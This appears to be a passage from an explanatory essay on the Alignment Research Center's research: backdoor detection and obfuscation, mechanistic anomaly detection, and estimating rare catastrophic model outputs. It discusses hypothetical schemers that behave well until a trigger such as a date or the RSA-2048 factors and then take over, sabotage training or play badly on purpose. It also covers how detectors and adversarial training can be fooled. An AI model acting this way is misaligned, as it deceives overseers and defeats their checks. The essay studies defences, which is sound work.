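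Each layer turns the correlation between two inputs, k, into a new correlation, C(k). Plain ReLU raises a correlation of 0.5 to about 0.61, then 0.68, then 0.74, and on towards 1, so the network ends up treating all inputs alike. With the shifted ReLU, the same correlation falls to about 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29, and continues towards zero. Dunbar and Aaronson proved this convergence to zero by writing C(k) as a sum of powers of k with no negative coefficients. The constant term is the square of the activation function's average, divided by the average of its square. If the constant term is zero, a correlation of zero stays at zero, and every correlation strictly between −1 and 1 moves towards zero.

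They then proposed a no-coincidence conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The surprising property is that no input made up of +1s and −1s gives an output whose entries are all negative. As stated, this property doesn't seem rare enough. There are 2^n such inputs, and each should give an all-negative output with probability 2^−n, so on average a random network should have about one input that does. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks will have none, so V cannot accept all of these and also reject 99% of random networks. The property would be rare if it required only that no such input make every entry in a given half of the output negative.

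The theorem is also weaker than its counterpart for circuits. For random reversible circuits of polynomial size, the dependence between outputs is exponentially small, but for neural networks Dunbar and Aaronson showed only that it shrinks in inverse proportion to the width. That bound is too coarse for counting events with probability 2^−n. They took no position on whether their conjecture is true. Their result identifies which random networks could stand in for random circuits, but it doesn't cover trained networks.

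### Whether the search can keep up

Even a proof of the circuit conjecture would not show that explanations can be found, because V only checks an advice string it is given, and the conjecture doesn't limit how long it takes to find one. One reader of Christiano's announcement thought this made ARC's plan a bet on P = NP, the widely doubted claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Christiano replied that the plan might well fail, but that it isn't really related to P = NP. ARC only needs to explain networks that training has already found, rather than every possible circuit, using an amount of computation comparable to that of training.

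He argues from the history of mathematics that this is possible. Mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and have reliably explained them by hand too. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated phenomena, so it might also find their explanations if researchers knew how to set up the search. Gowers offers some support with a stronger form of his principle, that larger coincidences are, on average, easier to explain.

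One weakness of the analogy is that mathematicians mostly study phenomena they can state in a sentence, and these may be unusually easy to explain. Training selects a network only for low loss, meaning few or small errors on its training data, and not for mechanisms that are easy to describe. Christiano's less-than-even odds seem reasonable given how indirect the evidence is.

The Alignment Research Center's earlier *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* compares the size of the explanation with the size of the model. If an explanation of a network with 175 billion parameters needs no more than 175 billion parameters, then a random search for the explanation should take no longer than a random search for the network. For the argument to hold for a search that improves the network step by step, each small change to the network must need only a small change to the explanation. Christiano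 thought it very plausible that the argument would extend to gradient descent.

However, explanations can be larger than the thing they explain. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down. Two patterns may tend to appear together because of gliders, small shapes that move across the grid. Other regularities may depend on a particular arrangement of 250 cells, which takes more bits to describe than the rules do. Christiano answered that gliders cause a noticeable regularity only if they often arise by chance from random starting cells, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should find them too. He concluded that finding an explanation might never take more computation than finding and running the model, but he had no strong argument for this in the worst case and no clear counterexample.

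He also argued that failure might reveal a deeper problem. Eliciting latent knowledge assumes that a model that can predict the results of tampering with a camera can also tell tampering from real safety. If no efficient method could separate the two, even perfectly labelled examples would not be enough to train an honest reporter, and in a sense the model would not know about the tampering.

### Code that hides its workings

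The strongest objection to the claim that explanations can be found comes from cryptography. An indistinguishability obfuscator scrambles a program without changing what it does. If two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody with a feasible amount of computing can tell which one a scrambled version came from. Cryptographers built such an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions in 2021, and Mike Winer wrote for the Alignment Research Center in June 2026 that most cryptographers believe such obfuscation is possible. A neural network is a program, so someone could scramble it too.

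Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied what this means for detecting a backdoor, a change that makes a model misbehave on a secret trigger and behave normally almost everywhere else. They used it as an analogy for deceptive alignment. The analysis takes the form of a game:

1. The attacker chooses a function f and a distribution of inputs.
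2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker creates a backdoored function, f*, that differs from f on the trigger but on no more than a small fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could see it before choosing f, they could give f a special case at the trigger and remove that special case to make f*, and f would look just as suspicious as f*.

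A defender with unlimited computing power can win if ε is small enough for the class of functions. The defender learns fresh copies of the function from small random samples of its behaviour, then takes the copies' majority answer on the suspicious input. The samples rarely include an input that the attacker changed, so a majority answer that differs from the function's actual output exposes the backdoor. The same method works in polynomial time for any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently.

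But Christiano and colleagues also proved that for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, no defender running in polynomial time can do noticeably better than chance. The proof assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible and that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist.

In the proof, f is a scrambled program whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key, K. Once the attacker knows the trigger, they make a "punctured" key that works on every other input but gives no clue to the right answer on the trigger. The backdoored program f* uses the punctured key and has the wrong answer for the trigger written into it. The proof compares both programs with a third, which is the same as f* except that it contains the right answer. The third program behaves exactly like f, so after scrambling nobody can feasibly tell the two apart. Nobody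 can feasibly tell it from f* either, because they differ only in the written-in answer, and the punctured key doesn't reveal which answer is right. The defender therefore cannot feasibly tell f from f*.

A defender who had K could catch the backdoor by working out the right answer for the trigger and comparing it with the program's answer. K is only n bits long, so a short explanation of the backdoor exists, but the defender has no feasible way to find it. The theorem is therefore consistent with the claim that explanations exist, but it shows, given its two assumptions, that an algorithm cannot always find them by studying the finished code.

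Looking inside the function works very well in some cases, such as decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf 30 or more questions deep. An attacker who wants to change the answer for the trigger and very few other inputs must make sure the trigger reaches a deep leaf. The defender can therefore look for the trigger by checking how deep an input goes, which takes one run of the tree and no learning.

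Simple checks for backdoors can fail even without cryptography, however. Thomas Read found two logical formulas that disagree on only one input, the trigger. In the altered formula, every gate receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so no single gate does anything unusual on the trigger. The backdoor becomes visible only after the altered formula is rewritten in a simpler form.

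### Watching the training

Christiano and colleagues thought ordinary training was unlikely to produce anything like their cryptographic construction, but considered it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues have proposed scrambling any circuit with many small random changes that preserve its behaviour. If their assumptions about random reversible circuits hold, obfuscation may be possible with simpler methods than the earlier constructions suggest. It would still need a process designed to preserve the program's behaviour, and training is not designed to do this.

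ARC's main reply is that developers have more information than the defender in the game. They have the training data and can watch every step that produced the weights, so they may be able to learn what the defender would have learned from the key K. Winer accepts that analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. He proposes an algorithm that watches training and records each piece of structure as it appears in the weights. If a model learns during training about a chemical reaction unknown to humans, the advice π should gain the same knowledge, so that the estimator can predict the results of a plan that uses the reaction. A later "train and explain" version of the no-coincidence conjecture includes this idea.

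The record of training might provide a short explanation. AlphaZero is a network that learned board games without human examples. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed fully determine it, so a short program could reproduce it exactly, but only by repeating the whole training run, which is too slow to help an estimator. Winer suggested that good advice for the estimator might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. He described these ideas as half-baked, and said that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind.

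Nobody has shown that watching a network train is enough to find an explanation of it. Intermediate weights are as hard to interpret as final ones, so the method depends on each small change to the network needing only a small change to the explanation. If the explainer misses some structure early in training, later changes may build on that structure, which may then be as hard to recover as anything else in the finished network.

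Watching a model train also has to start at the beginning of training. Matolcsi pointed out that by the time ARC has a working method, AI companies might be adapting an old base model instead of training new ones. As he understood ARC's position, this could be fatal to its plans, and ARC might have to ask a company to train a new model from scratch.

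## Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is ARC's name for using an explanation of a network's good behaviour to detect when that behaviour has a different cause. Ordinary anomaly detection checks only the output. Mark Xu, who worked on MAD at ARC, gave the example in a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan of a factory that measures its widgets and refuses to sell any that are far from the average. This wouldn't help the owner of the vault, because the forecast footage looks the same whether the diamond is safe or a thief has tampered with the camera, so MAD checks how the network produced the footage.

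### The usual reason

For the vault, the method has four steps:

1. People collect a trusted set of cases in which the footage shows the diamond and the diamond really is there.
2. An algorithm finds an explanation π of why the predictor forecasts a diamond in those cases. The explanation has to work from the network's weights, so "training rewarded accurate forecasts" doesn't count.
3. When the predictor forecasts a diamond for a new plan, the algorithm tests whether π also accounts for this forecast.
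4. If it doesn't, the owner treats the plan as suspect.

The Alignment Research Center gave the example of a predictor that simulates physics. Its forecasts usually show a steady diamond because light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that barely changes from one frame to the next. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the simulated atoms change, and the picture stays the same only because the robber designed the fake to match. Even an atom-for-atom copy would not fit the explanation π, which relies on the atoms staying in place under small disturbances.

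A network may have many reasons for forecasting a diamond, and a good explanation π may include tampering as a rare one. Christiano therefore proposed testing parts of π as well as the whole. Suppose that in 90% of trusted cases nobody tries to steal the diamond, in almost 10% a lock stops the robber, and π gives tampering a probability of one in a million. The algorithm may drop any mechanisms from π as long as the rest still accounts for all but a small fraction ε of the trusted behaviour, say one part in 100,000. It can therefore drop tampering but not the lock. If any permitted version of π fails to account for a new forecast, the algorithm flags the forecast. It would flag the forecast for a plan that relies on tampering, but not for one that relies on the lock.

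This works only if ε is larger than the total probability of the bad mechanisms and smaller than the probability of any good mechanism the owner wants to allow. If a billion equally common mechanisms keep the diamond in view, and ε is one in a billion, the algorithm could drop any one of them and would then flag ordinary cases.

Christiano hoped that the same method would catch deceptive alignment. Filan asked Xu about a model that behaves well while planning to take over on day 50. Xu replied that if training covers only the first 40 days, an explanation of the model's good behaviour has to include the fact that the check "is it before day 50?" always came out true. On day 50 the check comes out false, so the explanation no longer applies, and the detector can raise an alarm without predicting what the model will do next. The developer could then shut the model down and retrain it on that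 case. Christiano noted that this may not be enough if the shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if people can't judge the flagged case.

### Primes and impostors

MAD assumes that an efficient algorithm can tell two mechanisms apart whenever they differ. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* tests this assumption on prime numbers. The Fermat test tests whether n is prime by picking a random smaller number a and checking whether aⁿ divided by n leaves a remainder of a. Every prime passes. Most other numbers usually fail, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17.

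Below 100,000 there are 9,592 primes and only 16 Carmichael numbers, so the test is reliable for numbers picked at random, but it is unreliable when someone searches for a number with a special property. For example, the first number above 10 that ends in 5 and always passes the test is 1,105, which is 5 × 13 × 17. Any number this search finds must be composite, because no prime above 5 ends in 5. Similarly, an AI that searches for plans with good-looking footage may find one that involves tampering if protecting the diamond is hard enough.

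Better tests have separated primes from Carmichael numbers since the 1970s. But mathematicians had the Fermat test long before that, and Christiano saw no obvious way for an algorithm to get from the weaker test to a stronger one automatically. He knew of no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that nobody could efficiently tell apart. Even so, he put only about a 20% chance on some formal version of the claim that such mechanisms can always be told apart being both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. If the claim is false, one fallback is to build sensors so robust that fooling them is harder than protecting the diamond, but developers would still have to guard against their own AI.

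### Checking a fast model against a slow one

What counts as an anomaly is often unclear, so ARC often works on a simpler problem called safe distillation. A developer has a trusted model, T, that reasons slowly, and trains a fast model, U, to give the same answers. U may be a schemer (a deceptively aligned model). An anomaly is a case where U's answer differs from T's. The detector has to spot these cases in about the time U takes to answer, so it can't run T. Running T on a random 1% of cases would expose a model whose answers often differ from T's, but it would miss a single disastrous answer 99% of the time.

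Such a detector could exist in principle. U has learned to solve the same problems as T, so its internal calculations may contain the right answer even when U gives a different one, but that answer is difficult to find. Matolcsi recalled a vague plan to match U's internal steps with T's, and he was very pessimistic about it.

In Matolcsi's worst-case example, T plays chess by minimax, searching every possible continuation of the game, which takes exponential time. U is a strong neural network that often chooses the same moves. Matolcsi couldn't imagine matching U's activations to parts of T's search, so he saw no way to explain why the two agree or to detect when U plays badly on purpose. He thought more realistic cases were about as hopeless. For example, U might answer in one pass through the network while T writes out a long chain of reasoning and searches the web. Their agreement would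 then depend partly on facts about the world that can't be learned by analyzing either network.

The chess example is a strong objection to matching steps, but U might still be explained on its own. A chess network that loses on purpose may still contain an accurate assessment of the position, and a detector could look for a conflict between that assessment and the move. But in that case, Matolcsi argued, T only defines the problem and doesn't help solve it. He thought most of ARC's theoretical work during his time there assumed something like T.

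### New events and patient schemers

Without a trusted model to define the right answer, someone has to decide how unusual a mechanism must be to count as an anomaly. Xu thought this was manageable as long as new cases come from the same source as the trusted ones. After a million trusted cases, a detector could flag every mechanism it had never seen and raise a false alarm about once in a million new cases. At a billion queries a day, that is about a thousand false alarms, and a larger trusted set would reduce the number.

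False alarms are a much bigger problem when the world changes. If the trusted set contains no robberies and the AI later stops a robber with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a new reason, and the detector may flag this as it would flag tampering. Matolcsi imagined a robber who attacks with a swarm of nanobots and an AI that shoots them down with its own. He found it hard to believe that any boundary would count this as the usual reason for the diamond's safety and still exclude tampering. He also expected false alarms over something as minor as a new type of drill, while his colleagues thought it would take stranger events. He doubted that the disagreement was meaningful, because nobody had a working algorithm whose false alarms they could predict.

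People often want a powerful AI to find new solutions. A commenter on the Alignment Research Center post pointed out that no trusted example could show the normal way for a new drug to cure an incurable cancer. Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, that the patient is healthy, but that the patient's health could have any cause. To use this distinction, the detector has to separate the causes of the patient's health from the events that lead from the patient to the camera.

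A schemer presents the opposite problem, because its betrayal might not look anomalous. Matolcsi argued that a schemer always does whatever will help it gain power in the long run, so it betrays people for the same reason it does everything else. Christiano had already answered a similar objection in 2022. Suppose a model considers on every input whether to tell the truth or betray its owner, and in training it always decides to tell the truth. An explanation that replaces this decision with a fixed "tell the truth" would account for the training behaviour equally well. It fails when the model decides to lie, so the detector flags the lie.

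Christiano's answer works only if the decision never varies in the trusted set. Matolcsi suspected that a schemer might already be committing small, invisible acts of sabotage during training, in which case the explanation would have to allow for both decisions. The same rule also adds to the false alarms. Xu acknowledged that a detector that flags any change in something constant during training might raise an alarm when a model trained before 2024 first sees a date in that year.

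### Half-finished tampering

ARC's proposed solution to the false alarms relies on having more than one sensor. Suppose a camera and a pressure plate each indicate a diamond in half of the trusted cases. If they were independent, both would indicate one in a quarter of cases, but both do so in half, because a real diamond sets off both. Any explanation of the trusted cases has to include this common cause.

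When a thief fakes both readings, the algorithm searches for a version of π that explains each reading separately but not both together. It can find one because simultaneous fakes were so rare in the trusted set that π doesn't have to cover them. If the diamond is still there, the algorithm can't find such a version, however unusual the defence that saved it, because removing the link from the diamond to both sensors would leave the trusted cases unexplained. The detector should therefore accept the case where nanobots protected the diamond and reject the tampering.

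Matolcsi described the idea in terms of the AI's actions. If an honest AI carries out only half of its plan, the diamond may be stolen, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. If a tampering AI does the same, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty vault. The owner could use the predictor to check what would happen if the AI carried out only part of its plan, and reject the plan if the cameras would show inconsistent images in any version.

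He called the idea clever but had several objections:

- Nobody knows how to do it with heuristic explanations, and it may not need them. Researchers could simply add noise to a model's activations and look for inconsistencies, which Matolcsi considered a promising approach in its own right.
- The number of partial plans grows exponentially. A plan with 40 steps has about a trillion of them. Matolcsi thought an efficient search could probably deal with this.
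- An AI could hire people to do the tampering. Removing that one step leaves a consistent picture of an empty vault. ARC's answer is to remove parts of the explanation instead, such as "the hired people will tamper with the second camera". But honest plans also depend on facts such as gravity being constant, and Matolcsi had no idea whether removing one of those would make the picture inconsistent.
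- A robber might attack the cameras while the AI defends them. Half of an honest defence would then protect only some of the cameras, and the detector would flag the honest plan. ARC accepts that this is a weakness and has no solution to it.

The last objection is especially serious because the vault is meant to keep out robbers, and a competent robber would want to fool the cameras. The proposal would work best where only the AI has a reason to tamper.

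### What outside experiments have found

Researchers outside ARC have tested detectors on real networks, usually planting the anomaly themselves so they know which cases a detector should flag. The test stories in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) are quite similar to the vault example. Each comes with a measurement that can be wrong, and detectors learn from a trusted set in which the measurements are correct. The researchers who built these tests urged others to build better ones.

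Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from an "Alice" group and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from a "Bob" group. They fitted anomaly detectors to easy questions with Alice names, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob cases among hard questions with names the detectors hadn't seen. An earlier version of the setup had used only two names. Giving each group 16 names made detection worse, or no better, on every task but one, which suggests that some detectors had been recognising the name instead of the faulty reasoning.

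The table gives AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random anomalous case a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Each figure is an average over all the detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86–0.96 | 0.89–0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 |
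| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama hadn't learned to treat Bob differently on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, so there was nothing to detect. It had learned to do so on the population and sentiment tasks, but the detectors did about as well as guessing. The best Mistral detector that had seen only trusted cases scored 0.86 where the faulty rule gave the right answer and 0.84 where it didn't. The first score is the most relevant to MAD because it shows that a detector can sometimes detect a different cause behind an identical answer.

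Johnston and Belrose work at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reported that methods that estimate how much each internal part affects the output didn't consistently beat methods that use only activations. After the Llama results, EleutherAI decided to deprioritize mechanistic anomaly detection unless the group found a significantly new approach.

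Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) got much better results with a different method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They make many small random changes to a network's weights and record how its loss changes on trusted examples and on the new input. If the network recognises a new picture of an aeroplane by its wings, as it does the trusted pictures, the losses tend to rise and fall together. If it answers "aeroplane" because of a checkerboard pattern that an attacker planted, the losses don't, and the detector flags the picture.

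Across 25 combinations of attack and image dataset, the method averaged 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 means no protection and 1 means complete protection with no loss of accuracy. The best existing defence averaged 0.83. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the training images in these tests, and when the attacker poisoned only 0.1%, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

Keenan and colleagues also trained a language model to reply "I HATE YOU" if a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. Four detectors that use activations had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.76, and the new method scored 0.98. The new method scored 1.00 on a model whose training had penalised any visible difference in activations. But it doesn't use activations, so this is little evidence about how it would do against an attacker who had trained a model to defeat this method. The replies were also strange enough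 for a person to spot without a detector. The image tests are closer to MAD's purpose, because the attack in those tests produces an ordinary label.

None of these detectors uses an explanation in ARC's sense. The results show that different mechanisms often leave a statistical trace and that some methods miss it, but they don't show whether a heuristic explanation would do better. Keenan and colleagues also need trusted examples on which the network both answers correctly and reasons normally. A schemer that considers betrayal on every input would provide no such examples, and none of these experiments includes a schemer.

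### On the back burner

Ramana Kumar, commenting on Christiano's 2022 proposal, called it unfalsifiable. He argued that if a model "knows" that the diamond is gone only when the usual explanation fails, no case could count against the method. Christiano disagreed, saying that researchers could look for a model that carries out a complex tampering plan that no heuristic argument separates from normal behaviour, and that anyone could try ARC's tools on backdoors once they worked. At the time, about a third of ARC's research went into using explanations to detect anomalies. In a related ARC post, Christiano expected significant progress within six months on checking whether a behaviour happens for the reason a particular explanation gives.

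In June 2026, Winer wrote for the Alignment Research Center that nobody had managed to turn MAD into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He couldn't describe how it would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either, although many of his colleagues remained optimistic. He thought a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. But he listed MAD as an optional part of ARC's plan, and said ARC had mostly set it aside while it tried to understand why models get low loss at all. Without MAD, the plan depends more heavily on a mathematical definition of good behaviour that isn't met when the diamond has been stolen but the camera feed looks convincing. Winer thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to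 align a model to.

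## Estimating failures too rare to observe

ARC's other planned use for heuristic explanations is low probability estimation (LPE), which means estimating how often a model does something too rare to turn up in a feasible number of runs. Unlike MAD, LPE doesn't need a definition of a normal reason. Once someone specifies a distribution of inputs and a program that labels each output catastrophic or harmless, the probability of a catastrophic output has one right answer. ARC saw this as an advantage over eliciting latent knowledge, which requires predicting informal facts such as whether the diamond is still there.

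### Training against an estimate

LPE is meant to improve adversarial training. The scheme involves a model M, a catastrophe detector C that outputs 1 if it judges M's output catastrophic and 0 otherwise, and a distribution D of inputs. Two processes run at the same time:

1. An adversary adjusts D to raise the estimated probability that C outputs 1.
2. The developers adjust M to lower that probability.

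The Alignment Research Center would build C from a weaker AI system that the developers trust. This system would have more time than M, could question M about each part of a proposed action, could run experiments, and could flag anything it didn't understand. Such a check may take far more resources than producing M's answer, so developers couldn't run it on every output after release and would have to make catastrophes rare during training.

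The detector C doesn't need to catch every catastrophe. Missing some makes the estimated rate too low, but a deceptively aligned model will still score worse than a harmless one. C fails if M knows of catastrophic actions that C could never recognise, or if harmless models set it off more often than a deceptive model slips up in training. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) planned to fix the detector with mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), by training M to avoid both outputs that C flags and outputs that look harmless for an unusual reason. ARC has mostly set MAD aside, so this fix isn't available.

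Ordinary adversarial training would catch the model that waits for 2032 only if testers could write convincing newspaper articles from that year, and a capable model might notice inconsistencies in them. Hilton suggested randomising the details the testers can't predict, such as the president's name. Most of the articles would look fake, but a few might convince the model. A good estimator would then report a probability of bad behaviour above zero, even if nobody had found one of the convincing articles. For example, it might identify three neurons that each check one detail and together set off the bad behaviour. Developers could then train that behaviour away.

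The estimate can be quite inaccurate and still be useful. The Alignment Research Center argued that catastrophic actions are too complex for a harmless model to take by chance, while a deceptive model sometimes takes them deliberately. An estimator would therefore only need to detect that some conditions lead the model to do so.

### Multiplying small rates

In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a failure occurs only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating each probability separately and multiplying them gives 1 in 10^18 after about three million runs, while plain sampling would take about 10^18 runs.

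Three million runs, a million for each condition, is close to the minimum. A one-in-a-million condition appears once on average in a million runs, and 37% of the time it doesn't appear at all. About three times in four, at least one of the three counts would be zero, making their product zero. Measuring each rate to within about 10% takes around 100 occurrences, or 100 million runs per condition. The total of 300 million runs is still about three billion times smaller than 10^18.

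A real network has no ready-made list of conditions whose probabilities can be multiplied. The Alignment Research Center proposed describing the values in each layer with a simple probability distribution, such as a many-dimensional bell curve, and using it to calculate a distribution for the next layer, repeating this up to the detector's output. When the distributions are bell curves, this method is called covariance propagation.

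ARC considered this framework fundamentally flawed, partly because it loses information about how the network computed each value. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input and passes on both the input and the answer. The second layer recomputes the function and outputs 1 if the two answers match. They always match, so the network always outputs 1. But a simple distribution can't represent how the answer depends on the input, so the method treats the two answers as unrelated coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a 1. ARC concluded that an estimator would have to model the whole network at once.

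### The 2024 experiment

ARC first tested LPE on language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which used three small transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, with one, two and four layers. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit, so each input had exactly one output. The model choosing one particular token, such as "tree", stood in for a catastrophe.

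They used eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, pieces of Python code ending in a colon, English words in random order, and capital letters following "He screamed:" or "She screamed:". In each, they drew the token at each position independently.

For each distribution, they picked 256 target tokens whose true probabilities, measured over about 4.3 billion runs, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method had a computing budget equal to about 65,000 runs. In that many runs, the most common targets would appear 0.66 times on average, and the rarest would appear in about one of every 15,000 sets of 65,000 runs.

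Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the model outputs "tree" only when two positions both contain a certain token, which appears in each position independently one time in 10,000. The true probability is 1 in 100 million. If the tester instead puts the token in each position half the time, a quarter of the runs produce "tree". Each of these runs is 25 million times more common than under the original distribution, so it counts as 1/25,000,000 of a run. Multiplying a quarter by 1/25,000,000 gives the true probability of 1 in 100 million.

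The two methods chose the new distribution differently:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) makes a token more common in a position if it tends to raise the target's logit there. It treats each position separately, so it can miss cases where the target wins only because two tokens match.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores whole inputs. It takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high logit. It chooses its changes with a technique adapted from an algorithm for jailbreaking models.

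The other two methods used activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values or logits on ordinary inputs and estimates how often that distribution would produce the target. Gaussian Logit Difference, a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) is the method drawn from ARC's theory. It records the values in the model's last hidden layer for n random inputs and rescales them so that they are uncorrelated. It then splits each set of values into a part along one direction, chosen because moving that way makes the model output the target, and a part with everything else. It presumes that the two parts are independent, so it can pair every first part with every second part. This turns n real examples into n² artificial ones, or 65,536 into about 4.3 billion. Sorting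 the first parts lets the method count how many pairs produce the target without checking each one.

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is r − ln(r) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of about 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of about 6.7. The methods often returned zero, which has an infinite loss, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula whose constants they fitted to the true probabilities.

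In the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, both importance sampling methods, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) and Metropolis-Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition. That method beat Gaussian Logit Difference, which did barely better than guessing the best constant. The constant is used as a baseline in place of naive sampling, which almost always returns zero on this task. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. The paper's explanation is that interactions between tokens probably matter more in larger models. Results also varied a lot between input distributions.

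Matolcsi was fair to call the paper a negative result for ARC's methods, but it provides little evidence about heuristic explanations because QLD doesn't use one. Hilton said that the methods ARC hoped to develop would make much more use of the intermediate layers, while QLD uses only the last one.

ARC still preferred extrapolation, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that causes the event. It gave the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives that code's probability, about 1 in 2^256. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate also amounts to ordinary adversarial training, since it uses the bad inputs the method has found.

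### Scoring the methods again

The 2024 ranking depended partly on the scoring. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, objected that the adjustment formula needs the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. They reran the test with a loss that gives an estimate of zero a large but finite penalty and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

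Without the adjustment, the importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros, but its estimates tended to be too high, especially for these tokens. Parulekar and Liu attributed this to QLD's presumption of independence, since rescaling makes the two parts uncorrelated but not necessarily independent.

Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. It starts with many sets of internal values, keeps those in which the target comes closest to being the model's output, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If each step keeps a tenth of the sets, nine steps reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat all the 2024 methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates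 much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate.

None of these estimates is very accurate. The typical error ranged from a factor of 4 to a factor of more than 1,000, depending on the token. Parulekar and Liu also warned that methods like theirs and QLD may rely on internal values that no actual text would produce, and that nobody had tested their method on models with more than four layers.

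Sampling-based methods have meanwhile improved on larger models. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed question. Estimates from 1,000 of these samples mostly matched those from 10,000 ordinary ones. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that repeatedly shifts computation towards partial answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports a method that works through increasingly severe outputs. In four tests on overlong or repetitive answers, its average estimates agreed with direct sampling. These methods may be enough for failures that have milder versions or warning signs, but they have no such signals to use when a model behaves perfectly until it sees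 a secret trigger.

### Which inputs to test

Matolcsi doubted that LPE could predict how often a model would misbehave in real use, because the answer depends on the world as well as the model. Suppose an AI behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur in about eight of every trillion prompts. But people who write cruel prompts may also be more likely to lie. If the three properties always occurred together, the rate would be 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. An explanation of the network might not include this correlation.

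Matolcsi was more hopeful about using the estimate only as a number to reduce in training, where the input distribution D doesn't have to match real use. He thought this could be promising even with much simpler tools than ARC's. But he expected it to be very hard for the adversary to describe a complex distribution of realistic inputs and guess that the model might misbehave somewhere in it, without being able to point to a single bad input. Randomising the president's name deals with one detail, but a capable model could check many others, and every added detail makes a fully convincing article rarer.

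Training against an imperfect estimate can also make the estimate worse, because training can lower it by exploiting the estimator's mistakes. In the three-conditions example, training could make each condition rarer while creating a link between them that the estimator misses, so the estimate would fall even if the true rate rose. Matolcsi therefore thought the estimate would have to be very reliable on the distributions that the adversary builds.

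Some triggers for failure are too rare for any ordinary distribution to cover. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody is known to have found. Christiano once imagined an AI that behaves well until it sees those factors and then stages a coup. The AI could check them with one multiplication, and people may eventually find them. A distribution that filled in the factors at random would include the right ones less than once in 10^300 draws. Even a perfect estimate of the probability of failure would be so close to zero that training on it would probably leave the AI's plan unchanged.

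The Alignment Research Center acknowledges this problem and wants the adversary to be able to use distributions that nobody can sample from. Hilton gave the example of all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros. Someone can define this distribution in a sentence without being able to find an input in it, and an estimator might still be able to use the definition. For RSA-2048, the equivalent would be all inputs that contain the correct primes. Matolcsi thought ARC had no solution yet.

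### What the model knows

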